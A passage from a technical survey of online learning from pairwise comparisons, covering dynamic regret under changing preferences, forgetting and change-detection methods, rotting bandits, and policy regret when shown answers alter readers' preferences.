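| Each of 1,000 annotators | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| Each round | 1,000,000 | 10 |

In the last row the model is as flexible as an adversary that changes $\theta_t$ in every round, and the bound is useless. Less flexible versions need fewer weights. If $\theta_t=\theta_0+(t/T)\,\theta_1$, for example, the learner estimates only $2d$ weights, but the model can then describe a steady drift but not a sudden change in June.

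The reply works best when the same groups recur. An annotator who has made a thousand choices will probably make similar ones tomorrow, and a seasonal taste may return next year. But separate weights for June do not help the learner on the first of June if the change has never happened before, and separate weights for each annotator are impossible if nobody recorded who made each choice. In these cases the theorist still needs a model in which $\theta_t$ changes over time.

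### When prompts and preferences both change

The most realistic case combines new prompts with changing weights. For numerical feedback, *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (van Erven, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for this case. An oblivious adversary fixes the weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ in advance, while each set of answers $\mathcal D_t$ is drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The learner picks a single answer $x_t$ and sees a number whose mean is that answer's loss, which is linear in $\theta_t$. The benchmark is the best fixed policy $\pi$, a rule that picks an answer from any set.

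In terms of utility, the independence of prompts and preferences gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle\theta_t,\pi(\mathcal D_t)\rangle\Big]=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\Big\langle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t,\ \pi(\mathcal D)\Big\rangle\Big].$$

The best policy therefore picks, for each prompt, the answer that suits a person with the average weights, regardless of the date. If half the rounds have weights $(3,1)$ and half have $(1,3)$, it always answers the question about the sky with B.

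The algorithm represents each policy by the average features of the answers it would give. Suppose the questions about the sky and about France are equally common. The policy that always gives A and the one-word answer has average features $(0.9,\,0.6)$, while the policy that gives B and the one-word answer has $(0.7,\,0.9)$. These policies have average utilities of 3.3 and 3.0 with weights $(3,1)$, and 3.0 and 3.2 with weights $(2,2)$. Expected utility is linear in the average features, so the problem becomes an adversarial linear bandit with a fixed decision set, whose options are policies.

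This set depends on how often each prompt occurs, which is unknown, so the learner estimates the set from a sample of prompts and runs a linear bandit algorithm on the estimate. When the algorithm chooses a point, the learner approximates it by an average of simple policies, each of which maximises a linear score, and picks one at random. Van Erven and colleagues proved that these policies perform about as well on new prompts as on the sample. The remaining error acts like a small bias in the feedback, which the bandit algorithm must tolerate.

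Regret is of order $\min\{d^2\sqrt T,\ \sqrt{d^3T\log K}\}$, where $K$ is the largest number of answers to one prompt. For $d=10$ and a million rounds, $d^2\sqrt T$ comes to 0.1 per round. An earlier algorithm achieved $d\sqrt T$, but its running time grew like $T$ raised to a power proportional to $d$. If each option is a separate coordinate, the setting reduces to a sleeping bandit with random availability.

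Van Erven and colleagues list only algorithms with numerical feedback in their comparison of known results, and there seems to be no published version for pairwise comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fully general version is impossible because it would have to cover a prompt distribution that always offers the same two distant answers. Regret in that case can grow in proportion to $T$, as it can for any fixed list of options.

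Making two policies similar on average does not solve this. Suppose they agree on 95% of prompts, and on the rest, one gives A and the other gives the useless answer C, whose utility is 2.5 lower. The average difference is only 0.125, but people see either two identical answers or a very uneven pair, for which the logistic curve is already flat. A comparison version would need close alternatives for each prompt.

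A version looks feasible if win probabilities are linear in the utility difference. Two copies of the algorithm could each choose one answer, with a win as the reward. The quality of the other copy's answer shifts each copy's expected reward, but the shift does not depend on the copy's own policy, so an extra constant feature could absorb it. The regret in utility would then be the average of the two copies' regrets, up to a constant, and should still grow like $\sqrt T$.

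## When can a learner track changing preferences?

If people's weights change between March and June, the best fixed policy gives readers in both months whatever suits the average of the two. Dynamic regret sets a higher standard, because its benchmark may change along with the preferences. For any sequence of options $u_1,\dots,u_T$, it is

$$R_T(u_1,\dots,u_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\langle\theta_t,u_t\rangle-\frac{\langle\theta_t,x_t\rangle+\langle\theta_t,x'_t\rangle}{2}\right).$$

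Usually $u_t$ is the best option for $\theta_t$. If every $u_t$ is the same option, the formula gives static regret. *Non-Stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) traces the definition to Zinkevich (2003) and distinguishes worst-case bounds from universal bounds. Worst-case bounds use the best option in each round as $u_t$, while universal bounds hold for any sequence of $u_t$.

No learner can keep dynamic regret low if preferences change without limit, because the benchmark is chosen using advance knowledge of changes that the learner cannot predict. In the tone example, let a fair coin set $\theta_t$ to $+1$ or $-1$ in every round. Every learner then earns 0 on average, while the benchmark earns 1 per round, so expected dynamic regret over $T=10{,}000$ rounds is 10,000. The best fixed tone is the extreme that suits more of the rounds, and it earns only about $\sqrt{2T/\pi}\approx80$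 in total on average. A learner that always shows the neutral tone therefore has an expected static regret of about 80, even though its dynamic regret is 10,000.

Dynamic regret can also be much larger than static regret when the change is easy to follow. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with two options, one of which wins every comparison in the first half of the rounds and loses every comparison in the second half. A learner that shows this option throughout has almost no static regret, but its dynamic regret over 10,000 rounds is 2,500, where the regret in each round is the best option's probability of beating the option shown, minus one half.

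### How much change is there?

A useful dynamic bound has to depend on how much preferences change. The literature measures this in several ways:

- The number of switches, $S$, counts the rounds in which preferences differ from those of the round before. (Some papers count the stable segments instead, which gives one more.)
- The total variation, $V_T=\sum_t\max_{i,j}|P_t(i,j)-P_{t-1}(i,j)|$, adds up the largest change in any win probability.
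- The path length of the parameter, $\sum_t\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\rVert$, adds up how far the weights move.
- The path length of the benchmark, $\sum_t\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert$, adds up how far the best option moves.

These can disagree by orders of magnitude. The table gives them for three sequences of 10,000 rounds in the tone example, with win probabilities taken between the two extreme tones:

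| Preferences | Switches | Total variation | Path of $\theta$ | Path of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ slides steadily from $+1$ to $-1$ | 9,999 | 0.76 | 2 | 2 |
| $\theta$ alternates between $+1$ and $+0.5$ | 9,999 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 0 |
| $\theta$ alternates between $+0.01$ and $-0.01$ | 9,999 | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |

Measured by the number of switches, a slow slide appears as hard to track as 10,000 coin tosses. In the second row, the chatty extreme is always best, so a learner has nothing to track, but only the last column reflects this. In the third row, the value in the last column is very large, although a learner that ignores every change and stays neutral loses only 100 in total.

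### Forgetting old comparisons

The simplest way to track a change is to limit how much old data the learner uses.

- Restarts: the learner runs an ordinary algorithm for $H$ rounds, discards everything and begins again. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, favour this method because it needs no store of past data.
- Sliding window: in every round the learner fits its estimate to the last $w$ observations, which it has to keep in memory so that it can remove the oldest.
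- Discounting: the learner gives an observation from round $s$ the weight $\gamma^{t-s}$ in round $t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Its memory is then about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds long. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, argue that this suits gradual drift better than a sudden restart.

Consider again the readers who pick answer A over answer B 64.6% of the time in March and 19.8% of the time in June. After 10,000 comparisons in March, the learner should switch to B soon after the change:

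| What the learner uses | June comparisons before A's estimated win rate falls below one half | Standard error while preferences are stable |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 4,800 | 0.5 points |
| The last 1,000 | 330 | 1.5 points |
| All, with $\gamma=0.999$ | 390 | 1.1 points |
| Those since a restart, every 1,000 | at most 330 | 1.5 points before a restart, far more just after it |

A learner that forgets old comparisons reacts to change more than ten times as fast, but its estimates are noisier while preferences are stable. The best memory length depends on how fast preferences change.

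A short calculation shows how, and it gives the adversarial bounds a second use. Suppose that a learner has static regret of at most $d\sqrt H$ on any block of $H$ rounds, and that it restarts after each block. The $T/H$ blocks contribute $dT/\sqrt H$ in total. The best fixed option for a block may also fall short of the best option in each of its rounds. If $D$ is the diameter of the decision set, this shortfall is at most $D$ times the distance that $\theta$ moves within the block, in each round, or $DHP_T$ over all blocks, where $P_T$ is the path length of the parameter. Ignoring constants, the two amounts are equal at $H=(dT/P_T)^{2/3}$, and dynamic regret is then of order

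$$d^{2/3}P_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

The guarantee for a block must hold while $\theta$ is moving, and an adversarial bound provides this. Wang and colleagues mention this approach for linear bandits with numerical feedback and note that it requires the set of options to stay fixed and the learner to know $P_T$. For pairwise comparisons, the $d\sqrt T$ rate in *Dueling in the Dark* would give the same result. The same calculation with the $T^{2/3}$ static rate that Lu and colleagues proved for smooth utilities gives $P_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, leaving out $d$.

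### Detecting a change

Restarting on a schedule wastes data if preferences are stable. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, therefore also study learners that look for changes and discard data only when they find one. They assume that preferences stay fixed within each of $M$ segments and that every segment has a Condorcet winner. Their algorithm, Monitored Dueling Bandits, works with any dueling bandit algorithm designed for fixed preferences:

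1. In most rounds, the ordinary algorithm chooses the pair.
2. In a fixed fraction of rounds, the learner instead takes the next pair from a list of all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs.
3. For each pair, it keeps the last $w$ results from these extra comparisons and counts one option's wins in the older and the newer half.
4. If the two counts for any pair differ by more than a threshold, the learner resets everything, including the ordinary algorithm.

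The learner needs the extra comparisons because, once it has settled on A, it would otherwise never detect that B has overtaken it. These comparisons add regret of order $K\sqrt{MT}$, up to logarithms, to what the ordinary algorithm would have if it restarted in each segment. With ten options there are 45 pairs, so if the learner uses a tenth of its rounds for monitoring, filling windows of 200 results takes 90,000 rounds. The March-to-June reversal would then be obvious, with about 65 wins in one half of the window and 20 in the other. A gradual change could escape detection altogether, because the two halves of a window might never differ enough to reveal it, even as preferences reverse completely.

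For weak regret, which counts only the better option of each pair, Kolpaczki and colleagues found a method that doesn't need to monitor for changes. An incumbent plays a challenger until one of them reaches a set number of wins. This number rises with each successive victory of the same incumbent and drops back when the incumbent loses. Regret is at most $21KM\log(K+T)/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which a segment's winner beats another option. The learner doesn't need to know $M$ or $T$, but the required number of wins depends on $\Delta$. With $K=10$ options, $M=10$ segments, $T=10^6$ rounds and $\Delta=0.1$, the bound is 2.9 million, which exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. With $\Delta=0.3$, it is about 320,000.

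### Learning at several speeds at once

A designer rarely knows in advance how fast preferences will change. For numerical rewards, Zhao and colleagues use a second bandit algorithm to choose the restart period. This algorithm divides the run into episodes of about $d\sqrt T$ rounds, tries one restart period in each, and uses the episode's total reward to evaluate that period. With $d=10$ and a million rounds, it has 100 episodes to choose among about eleven periods.

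This does not transfer directly to comparisons, because they reveal only differences in utility. If the learner compares two of its own options, every round has one winner and one loser, however good or bad the pair is. The results of an episode therefore don't measure how well its restart period worked.

Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by running all the speeds on the same comparison:

1. About $\log T$ copies of gradient descent, each with a different step size, propose a setting.
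2. The system takes a weighted average of the proposals and shows two options on either side of it, at distance $\delta$.
3. The person's choice gives one gradient estimate $\hat g_t$.
4. Every copy moves along $\hat g_t$ by its own step size.
5. Copies whose proposals score well on $\langle\hat g_t,w\rangle$ gain weight in the average.

One comparison can serve every copy because $\langle\hat g_t,w\rangle$ has a value at any $w$, including settings that nobody has seen. Dynamic regret is of order

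$$T^{3/4}\sqrt{1+P_T/D}$$

for any benchmark sequence that does not depend on the learner's random choices. Here $P_T$ is the path length of the benchmark, and the learner does not need to know it.

The copies can use different step sizes but must share the distance $\delta$, because changing it would change the pair shown. Lu and colleagues set $\delta$ in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$. A learner that knew the path length $P_T$ could do better by using a larger $\delta$ when preferences move fast. The noise contributes $\sqrt{T(1+P_T/D)}/\delta$ to regret and the bias contributes $\delta T$, so the best distance would be $\big((1+P_T/D)/T\big)^{1/4}$. The regret bound would then grow with the fourth root of $1+P_T/D$ instead of its square root. When $P_T/D$ is 15, not knowing the path length doubles the bound.

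For numerical feedback with general convex losses, *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization: A Comprehensive Study* (2025) gives a rate of $P_T^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ when the learner sees one value per round and tunes its method to the path length. Ignoring other factors, the rate from comparisons is smaller for path lengths up to about $T^{1/6}$, which is 10 for a million rounds.

### Tracking the winner among K options

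For a fixed list of options, Saha and Gupta extend their method of two competing copies of EXP3. Ordinary exponential weights adapt badly, because an option that has been poor for a long time has a tiny weight and must make up its entire deficit before the learner shows it often. After every round, Saha and Gupta therefore add a small share of the total weight to each option:

$$W_{t+1}(k)=W_t(k)\,e^{\eta\hat g_t(k)}+e\alpha\sum_jW_t(j),\qquad \alpha=\frac1T.$$

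No option's share can then fall much below $1/T$. With $T=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.02$, an option at this floor needs an estimated lead of about 460 wins to catch up, even if it had already lost thousands of comparisons.

The analysis again uses defeat regret, but lets the benchmark option change from round to round. If $S$ is the number of stable segments, regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$ when the learner knows $S$ and $S\sqrt{KT}$ when it does not. If the learner instead knows the total variation $V_T$, regret is of order $(V_TK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Proven lower bounds match the rates for known $S$ and known $V_T$ up to logarithmic factors. Which of these two rates is smaller depends on how preferences change. With ten options and a million rounds, a single complete reversal gives about 4,500 from the segment rate and 21,500 from the variation rate. A steady drift with the same total variation still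 gives 21,500 from the variation rate, but the segment rate then exceeds the number of rounds.

In simulations where win probabilities followed random walks, regret grew as the theory predicts. But REX3, the algorithm of Gajane and colleagues, did almost as well even though it has only a static guarantee. These tests therefore give little evidence that extra mechanisms for tracking preferences matter when changes are mild.

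Much of the change that these measures count is irrelevant. Suppose that one option beats each of two others 55% of the time in every round, while the other two take turns beating each other with certainty. The best option never changes, but both the number of switches and the total variation are about $T$. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore count only changes of the Condorcet winner, $S^{\mathrm{CW}}$, which is zero here. Their algorithm, ANACONDA, assumes that every round has such a winner and does not need to know how often it changes:

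1. The learner keeps a set of good options and draws both members of each pair at random from those currently active.
2. It eliminates an option if, over some stretch of rounds, another has beaten it by more than chance would explain.
3. At random times, it brings back all the options for a limited period, called a replay, because an eliminated option may have become the best.
4. When no good options remain, it starts again.

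Short replays are frequent and long ones are rare, so the learner can catch large changes quickly and small ones eventually. Regret is of order $K\sqrt{(S^{\mathrm{CW}}+1)T}$, up to logarithms. The dependence on $T$ and on the number of changes is optimal, but the logarithmic factor is $(\log T)^3$, which is about 2,600 at a million rounds. The bound therefore shows how regret grows but is too loose to be a useful limit at that scale.

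Even a change of winner may not matter if the old winner remains almost as good or soon returns. A shift is significant only once each of the $K$ options has fallen short of the current winners by a total of at least $\sqrt{Kn}$ over some stretch of $n$ rounds. A learner would incur about this much regret over $n$ rounds even if preferences were fixed. With ten options, the threshold over 1,000 rounds is 100.

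Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, found that whether a learner can exploit this depends on how consistent preferences are within a round. Their counterexample has three options. In half of the rounds, chosen at random, option 1 always beats option 3, while option 2 narrowly loses to option 1 and narrowly beats option 3. In the other half, these results are reversed. Option 2 is safe because it is never far behind the winner, so no significant shift occurs. But averaged over the two kinds of round, every comparison is a fair coin toss, and the data would be identical if option 1 or 3 were the safe one. No algorithm can guarantee regret below $T/8$ on all such problems.

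The example is impossible under a Bradley-Terry utility, because two options that are both nearly tied with a third must be nearly tied with each other. Two conditions rule out such examples. If $i$ is preferred to $j$ and $j$ to $k$, then the margin of $i$ over $k$ must be at least as large as each of the other two margins (strong stochastic transitivity) and at most their sum (the stochastic triangle inequality). Suk and Agarwal proved that a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{K(\tilde L+1)T}$, up to logarithms, when both conditions hold, where $\tilde L$ is the unknown number of significant shifts. If either condition fails, regret can be proportional to $T$ even without any significant shift. Bradley-Terry satisfies both conditions, so assuming such a utility makes tracking easier.

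### Drifting weights and a flawed proof

When options have features, the learner can track $\theta_t$ instead of every option separately. Most of the theory concerns learners that show one option and see a noisy number with mean $\langle\theta_t,x_t\rangle$. They estimate $\theta_t$ by least squares with restarts, a window or discounting, and then choose optimistically. Leaving out a small term from regularisation, the error of the estimate has two parts:

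$$\hat\theta_t-\theta_t=V^{-1}\sum_sx_sx_s^\top(\theta_s-\theta_t)\;+\;V^{-1}\sum_sx_s\epsilon_s,$$

where $V$ is the sum of all $x_sx_s^\top$ plus a multiple of the identity, and $\epsilon_s$ is the noise. The first part is the error from drift. It looks like a weighted average of past changes, so one might expect it to be no longer than the distance that $\theta$ has moved. Several papers relied on this and stated regret of order $d^{2/3}P_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which matches a lower bound by Cheung and colleagues.

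The expectation is correct with one feature, but it can fail badly with two. Suppose the weights on accuracy and brevity start at $(3,1)$, and the learner compares many pairs that differ by 0.5 in accuracy alone. It learns that the utility difference is 1.5. The weights then drift to $(3.2,\,1)$, and the learner compares pairs that differ by 0.5 in accuracy and 0.05 in brevity, for which the utility difference is 1.65. The only weights that fit both results are $(3,3)$. The true weight on accuracy has moved by only 0.2, but the estimated weight on brevity is wrong by 2 because the learner attributes the change in the accuracy weight to brevity.

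Zhao and colleagues located the error in the published proofs, including an early version of their own. The argument treated $V^{-1}\sum x_sx_s^\top$, with the sum over only the earlier rounds, as if it were symmetric. Its eigenvalues are harmless, but eigenvalues do not limit how far an asymmetric matrix can stretch a vector. They also constructed a sequence of features for which no constant bound on this stretching can hold. Their corrected analysis gives regret of order $d^{7/8}P_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ for the restart, window and discount methods. Wang and colleagues improved this to $d^{3/4}P_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ by taking the number of features into account when setting the discount factor:

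$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{P_T}{dT}}.$$

For $d=10$, a million rounds and $P_T=1$, this is a memory of about 3,200 rounds.

Yes-or-no feedback with a logistic link adds another difficulty. Faury, Russac and colleagues (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift*, explain that drift can push the estimate outside the set of allowed weights, where the smallest slope of the link is much smaller and regret bounds worsen exponentially with the distance. The learner therefore has to move its estimate back into the set without losing accuracy, which is hard because noise and drift produce errors of different shapes. Faury and colleagues' method has regret of order $d^{9/10}P_T^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ in general, and $d^{2/3}P_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ if every option has only one non-zero feature. Wang and colleagues measure both errors in the same norm, which allows a simpler correction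 and restores the rate $d^{3/4}P_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) lists Faury and colleagues' method as lacking a guarantee of polynomial running time, and develops a discounted form of mirror descent instead.

For $d=10$, a million rounds and a parameter path length of 1, ignoring constants, logarithms and the slope of the link:

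| Method | Average regret | Must the options stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.046 | – |
| Restarts of an adversarial linear bandit | 0.046 | Yes |
| MASTER (Wei and Luo, 2021), which detects changes | 0.10 | Yes |
| Discounting (Wang and colleagues) | 0.18 | No |
| Least squares with restarts (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.24 | No |
| Discounting, logistic link (Faury and colleagues) | 0.50 | No |

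Without knowing the path length, MASTER achieves regret on the order of the smaller of $dP_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and $d\sqrt{ST}$, where $S$ is the number of times preferences switch. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether a learner can achieve the optimal rate when the options change from round to round. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) has since shown that a learner that knows the path length can achieve the optimal dependence on $T$ and $P_T$, up to logarithmic factors, by treating the drift as a small error in a model with fixed weights.

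The logistic results should carry over to pairwise comparisons, because a comparison is a yes-or-no observation with features $z_t=x_t-x'_t$ and the same estimator applies. In the regret argument for contextual dueling bandits, the error from drift adds to the uncertainty $b_t\lVert z_t\rVert$ in each round. A learner that picks pairs by the contextual dueling bandit rule and discounts old comparisons would have regret of order $d^{3/4}P_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, up to a factor that depends on the link. This is a sketch and not a published theorem. The bound is consistent with the earlier examples of regret proportional to $T$ for fixed lists of options, because the path length in those examples is also proportional to $T$.

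### When is a dynamic bound worth having?

Return to the tone example with $\theta_t=+1$ in 60% of a million rounds and $-1$ in the rest, but let the two tastes alternate in long blocks. The best fixed tone earns 0.2 per round and a perfect tracker earns 1. Each reversal moves the best option by 2, the full diameter of the set, so $P_T/D$ is the number of reversals. Ignoring constants, Lu and colleagues' algorithm has static regret of at most 0.032 per round, and its dynamic regret depends on how often the taste reverses:

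| Reversals | Dynamic bound, per round | Earnings the dynamic bound guarantees | Earnings the static bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 99 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 999 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 9,999 | 3.2 | nothing | 0.17 |

The dynamic bound guarantees more than the static bound up to about 690 reversals, or one every 1,450 rounds, and less beyond that. In general, the dynamic bound is informative only while $P_T/D$ is well below $\sqrt T$. With constants included, the static bound for this example is about 0.21 per round after a million rounds, which would cancel the 0.2 that the best fixed tone earns.

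A bound on one kind of regret does not in general imply a useful bound on the other. The best option of each round earns at least as much as any fixed option, so a limit on worst-case dynamic regret also limits static regret, but this limit is useless if preferences change often, as in the last row. The coin-toss example shows that static regret can be tiny while dynamic regret is as large as the number of rounds. However, a single run of Lu and colleagues' algorithm has both guarantees, because a constant benchmark has a path length of zero.

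The most informative benchmark may lie between the two extremes. Suppose that $\theta_t$ is $+1$ in a random 80% of the first 500,000 rounds and in a random 20% of the last 500,000. The best fixed tone earns about zero. The best tone for each round changes about 320,000 times, so the regret bound against it is 18 per round, which is too large to be useful. A benchmark that uses a chatty tone in the first half and a formal tone in the second changes only once and earns 0.6 per round. The bound against this benchmark, still ignoring constants, guarantees the learner at least 0.55 per round, even if the learner isn't told when the change will come.

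## What if the answers shown change the preferences?

In the models so far, preferences may change, but the answers the learner shows don't affect how they change. Real readers' preferences may depend on what they have been shown, so the learner may influence the preferences it is trying to learn. For example, someone who has read a hundred witty answers may tire of wit, and someone used to one-line answers may lose patience with paragraphs.

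### Options that wear out

In the simplest model of this kind, an option's value falls as it is shown. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) gives the examples of adverts that lose their effect and crowd workers who get bored. In each round the learner shows one of $K$ options and receives a noisy reward. The mean reward for the $n$-th showing of option $i$ is $\mu_i(n)$, which is positive and never rises with $n$. This mean depends only on $n$, not on the round, so an option keeps its value while it isn't shown.

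Regret compares the learner with the best sequence of choices rather than the best single option. The best sequence always shows the option whose next showing is worth most. Since an option's value falls with each showing, this greedy rule collects the $T$ largest values available.

One of the paper's simulations can serve as an example of readers who tire of a style. Over 30,000 rounds, a plain answer is always worth 0.5, while a witty one is worth 1 for its first 7,500 showings and 0.4 after that. The best plan shows 7,500 witty answers and 22,500 plain ones, in any order, for a total value of 18,750. Showing only witty answers gives 16,500, and showing only plain ones gives 15,000. A learner that averages all its results would not switch to plain answers within the 30,000 rounds, because the witty average stays above 0.5 until readers have seen another 37,500 witty answers after the first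 7,500.

Levine and colleagues' algorithm first shows every option $M$ times, then always picks the option with the highest average over its own last $M$ showings, however long ago those were. Their formula sets $M$ to about 1,240 here, so the learner shows roughly 1,000 stale jokes before it detects the change and loses about 100 in total. In 100 runs of this simulation, a version that does not need to know $T$ always beat three standard algorithms, including two that phase out old data according to its age. Its regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms.

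Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, improved this to $\sqrt{KT}$, the rate for options whose values never change. For ten options and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 316 instead of 1,000. Their algorithm, FEWA, uses many windows at once:

1. It averages the last $h$ results of each option, starting with $h=1$.
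2. It drops any option that trails the best by more than the noise in such averages could explain.
3. It increases $h$ by one and repeats the test on the options that remain.
4. When $h$ reaches the number of times that one of these options has appeared, it shows that option.

An option has to pass at every window length, so nobody has to choose one in advance.

There seems to be no published version for pairwise comparisons. The difficulty is that a comparison reveals only a difference in utility, which can rise or fall depending on which option wears out faster. If witty answers begin to beat plain ones more often, people may have tired of the plain ones. A reference option that never wears out would help, because every other option could then only do worse against it over time. But the learner would have to keep showing the reference, even if it was a poor option.

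### Change with use and change with time

Bandit theorists call an option rested if its value changes only when the learner shows it, and restless if its value changes with time regardless. Puns are rested if a reader tires of them only by seeing them. A joke about this week's news is restless because it goes stale even if the learner never shows it. Work on changing pairwise preferences, such as that of Kolpaczki and colleagues, covers drift and sudden shifts over time.

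Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, showed that a learner need not know which kind of decline it faces. Their algorithm, RAW-UCB, gives each option the score

$$\min_{h}\big\{\text{average of its last }h\text{ results}+\text{margin of error for }h\text{ results}\big\}$$

and shows the option with the highest score. Because values only fall, every term in the minimum is very likely to be an upper limit on the option's next value, so the learner can safely use the lowest. If values could rise, an old average would say little about the next result, and the learner would have to keep checking options that had done badly.

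An algorithm can handle either kind of decline alone, but none can handle both at once. Suppose a topical answer is worth 0.5 for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds and nothing afterwards. A witty answer is worth 1, either every time it is shown or only the first 5,000 times. If the witty answer keeps its value, the learner should show it in every round. If it doesn't, the learner should show topical answers for the first 5,000 rounds and witty ones after that, which earns 7,500 in total, compared with 5,000 for always showing the answer that is currently worth more.

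During the first half, the learner cannot tell which case it is in. If it shows $x$ topical answers then, it loses $0.5x$ in the first case and at least $2{,}500-0.5x$ in the second. These losses add up to at least 2,500, so one of them is at least 1,250, or $T/8$. Seznec and colleagues proved this lower bound for every learner.

Boredom can also wear off. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2021) lets an option's value depend on how long ago it last took part in a switch between options. This covers both gradual satiation and periodic tastes, but computing the best schedule is NP-hard even when the values are fully known.

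### Why ordinary regret misleads

A bound for an oblivious adversary holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance, so it does not apply when preferences depend on what the learner shows. Some algorithms also have bounds against adaptive adversaries, but the benchmark in those bounds is strange.

Let $u_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the utility in round $t$ after the learner has shown $x_1,\dots,x_t$. Ordinary regret against a fixed option $y$ is

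$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(u_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)-u_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\Big).$$

The first term swaps in $y$ for a single round and keeps the learner's history. It describes people who react to one set of answers while secretly reading another. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore proposed policy regret, which compares the learner with what would have happened if it had shown $y$ all along:

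$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(u_t(y,\dots,y)-u_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\Big).$$

For an oblivious adversary the two are the same. For one that reacts, they can rank learners in opposite orders. Suppose a sober headline is worth 0.8 and a sensational one 0.9, but each sensational headline costs trust and lowers the value of whatever comes next by 0.7. Leaving aside the first round, a system that is always sensational earns 0.2 per round, and one that is always sober earns 0.8:

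| What the system shows for 10,000 rounds | Earnings | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sensational | 2,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Always sober | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The sensational system has no ordinary regret because, once trust is gone, a sober headline would earn only 0.1. As Arora and colleagues put it, an algorithm can achieve low regret by making its competitors look bad.

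### What policy regret allows

If the adversary's memory is unlimited, no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$. To see why, consider two options. Any learner chooses one of them in the first round with probability at least $1/2$. The adversary makes every later round worthless if the learner chose that option first, and perfect otherwise. The learner loses at least $T/2$ on average, but its ordinary regret is zero because its choices after the first round make no difference.

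The situation improves if people forget. Suppose utility depends only on the current option and the previous $m$. Arora and colleagues take any bandit algorithm with ordinary regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds and make it act in batches. The learner shows the same option for $\tau$ rounds, gives the algorithm the average result as if it came from one round, and then lets it choose again. Policy regret is at most

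$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The middle term covers the first $m$ rounds of each batch, when people are still reacting to the previous option. With $K$ options, a batch length of order $T^{1/3}$ gives policy regret of order $(m+1)(K\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For ten options and a million rounds, the leading term is 0.11 per round if people remember one round and 0.60 if they remember ten.

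For linear utilities, the same method gives $T^{3/4}$ regret if the learner does not know $m$. If the learner knows $m$, it can discard the first $m$ results of each batch. The remaining results depend only on the option in that batch, so a guarantee against an oblivious adversary is enough, and the barrier algorithm of Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin gives $T^{2/3}$. The paper leaves open whether any of these rates is the best possible.

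Rotting bandits do not fit this result, because an option's value depends on every past time it was shown. Their analysis assumes that values only fall, instead of assuming a short memory. A short memory is also not always enough under *complete policy regret*, a stronger standard that compares the learner with more than constant choices. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) describes games in which the adversary's memory is bounded but no efficient algorithm can keep this regret low.

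### Comparisons cannot reveal a general loss of trust

Batching relies on numerical results, but with pairwise comparisons, even a memory of one round can make low policy regret impossible. In the headline example, the sensational headline is always worth 0.1 more than the sober one, so it wins 52.5% of comparisons whether or not readers trust the site. In a second hypothetical world, sober headlines rather than sensational ones lower the next round's value by 0.7, perhaps because they bore people. The sensational headline still wins 52.5% of comparisons.

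The data are the same in both worlds, but the best policy is to show only sober headlines in the first and only sensational ones in the second. If a share $c$ of the headlines shown are sensational, policy regret per round is $0.6c$ in the first world and $0.8(1-c)$ in the second. Whatever the learner does, its regret is at least 0.34 per round in one of them. The learner cannot infer the overall level of utility from Bradley-Terry choices, and the harm here affects only that level. It would need some other signal, such as a rating or whether the reader comes back.

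The model of Tsuchiya and colleagues, in which the pair shown moves the reader to a new state, only partly solves this if the state is the reader's mood. Their benchmark follows the states that a fixed policy would have produced. But the learner must observe the mood, and the model measures loss in Borda scores, which compare the options with one another within a state. A state in which readers dislike everything equally therefore counts as no worse than one in which they like everything equally.

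### When each option has its own state

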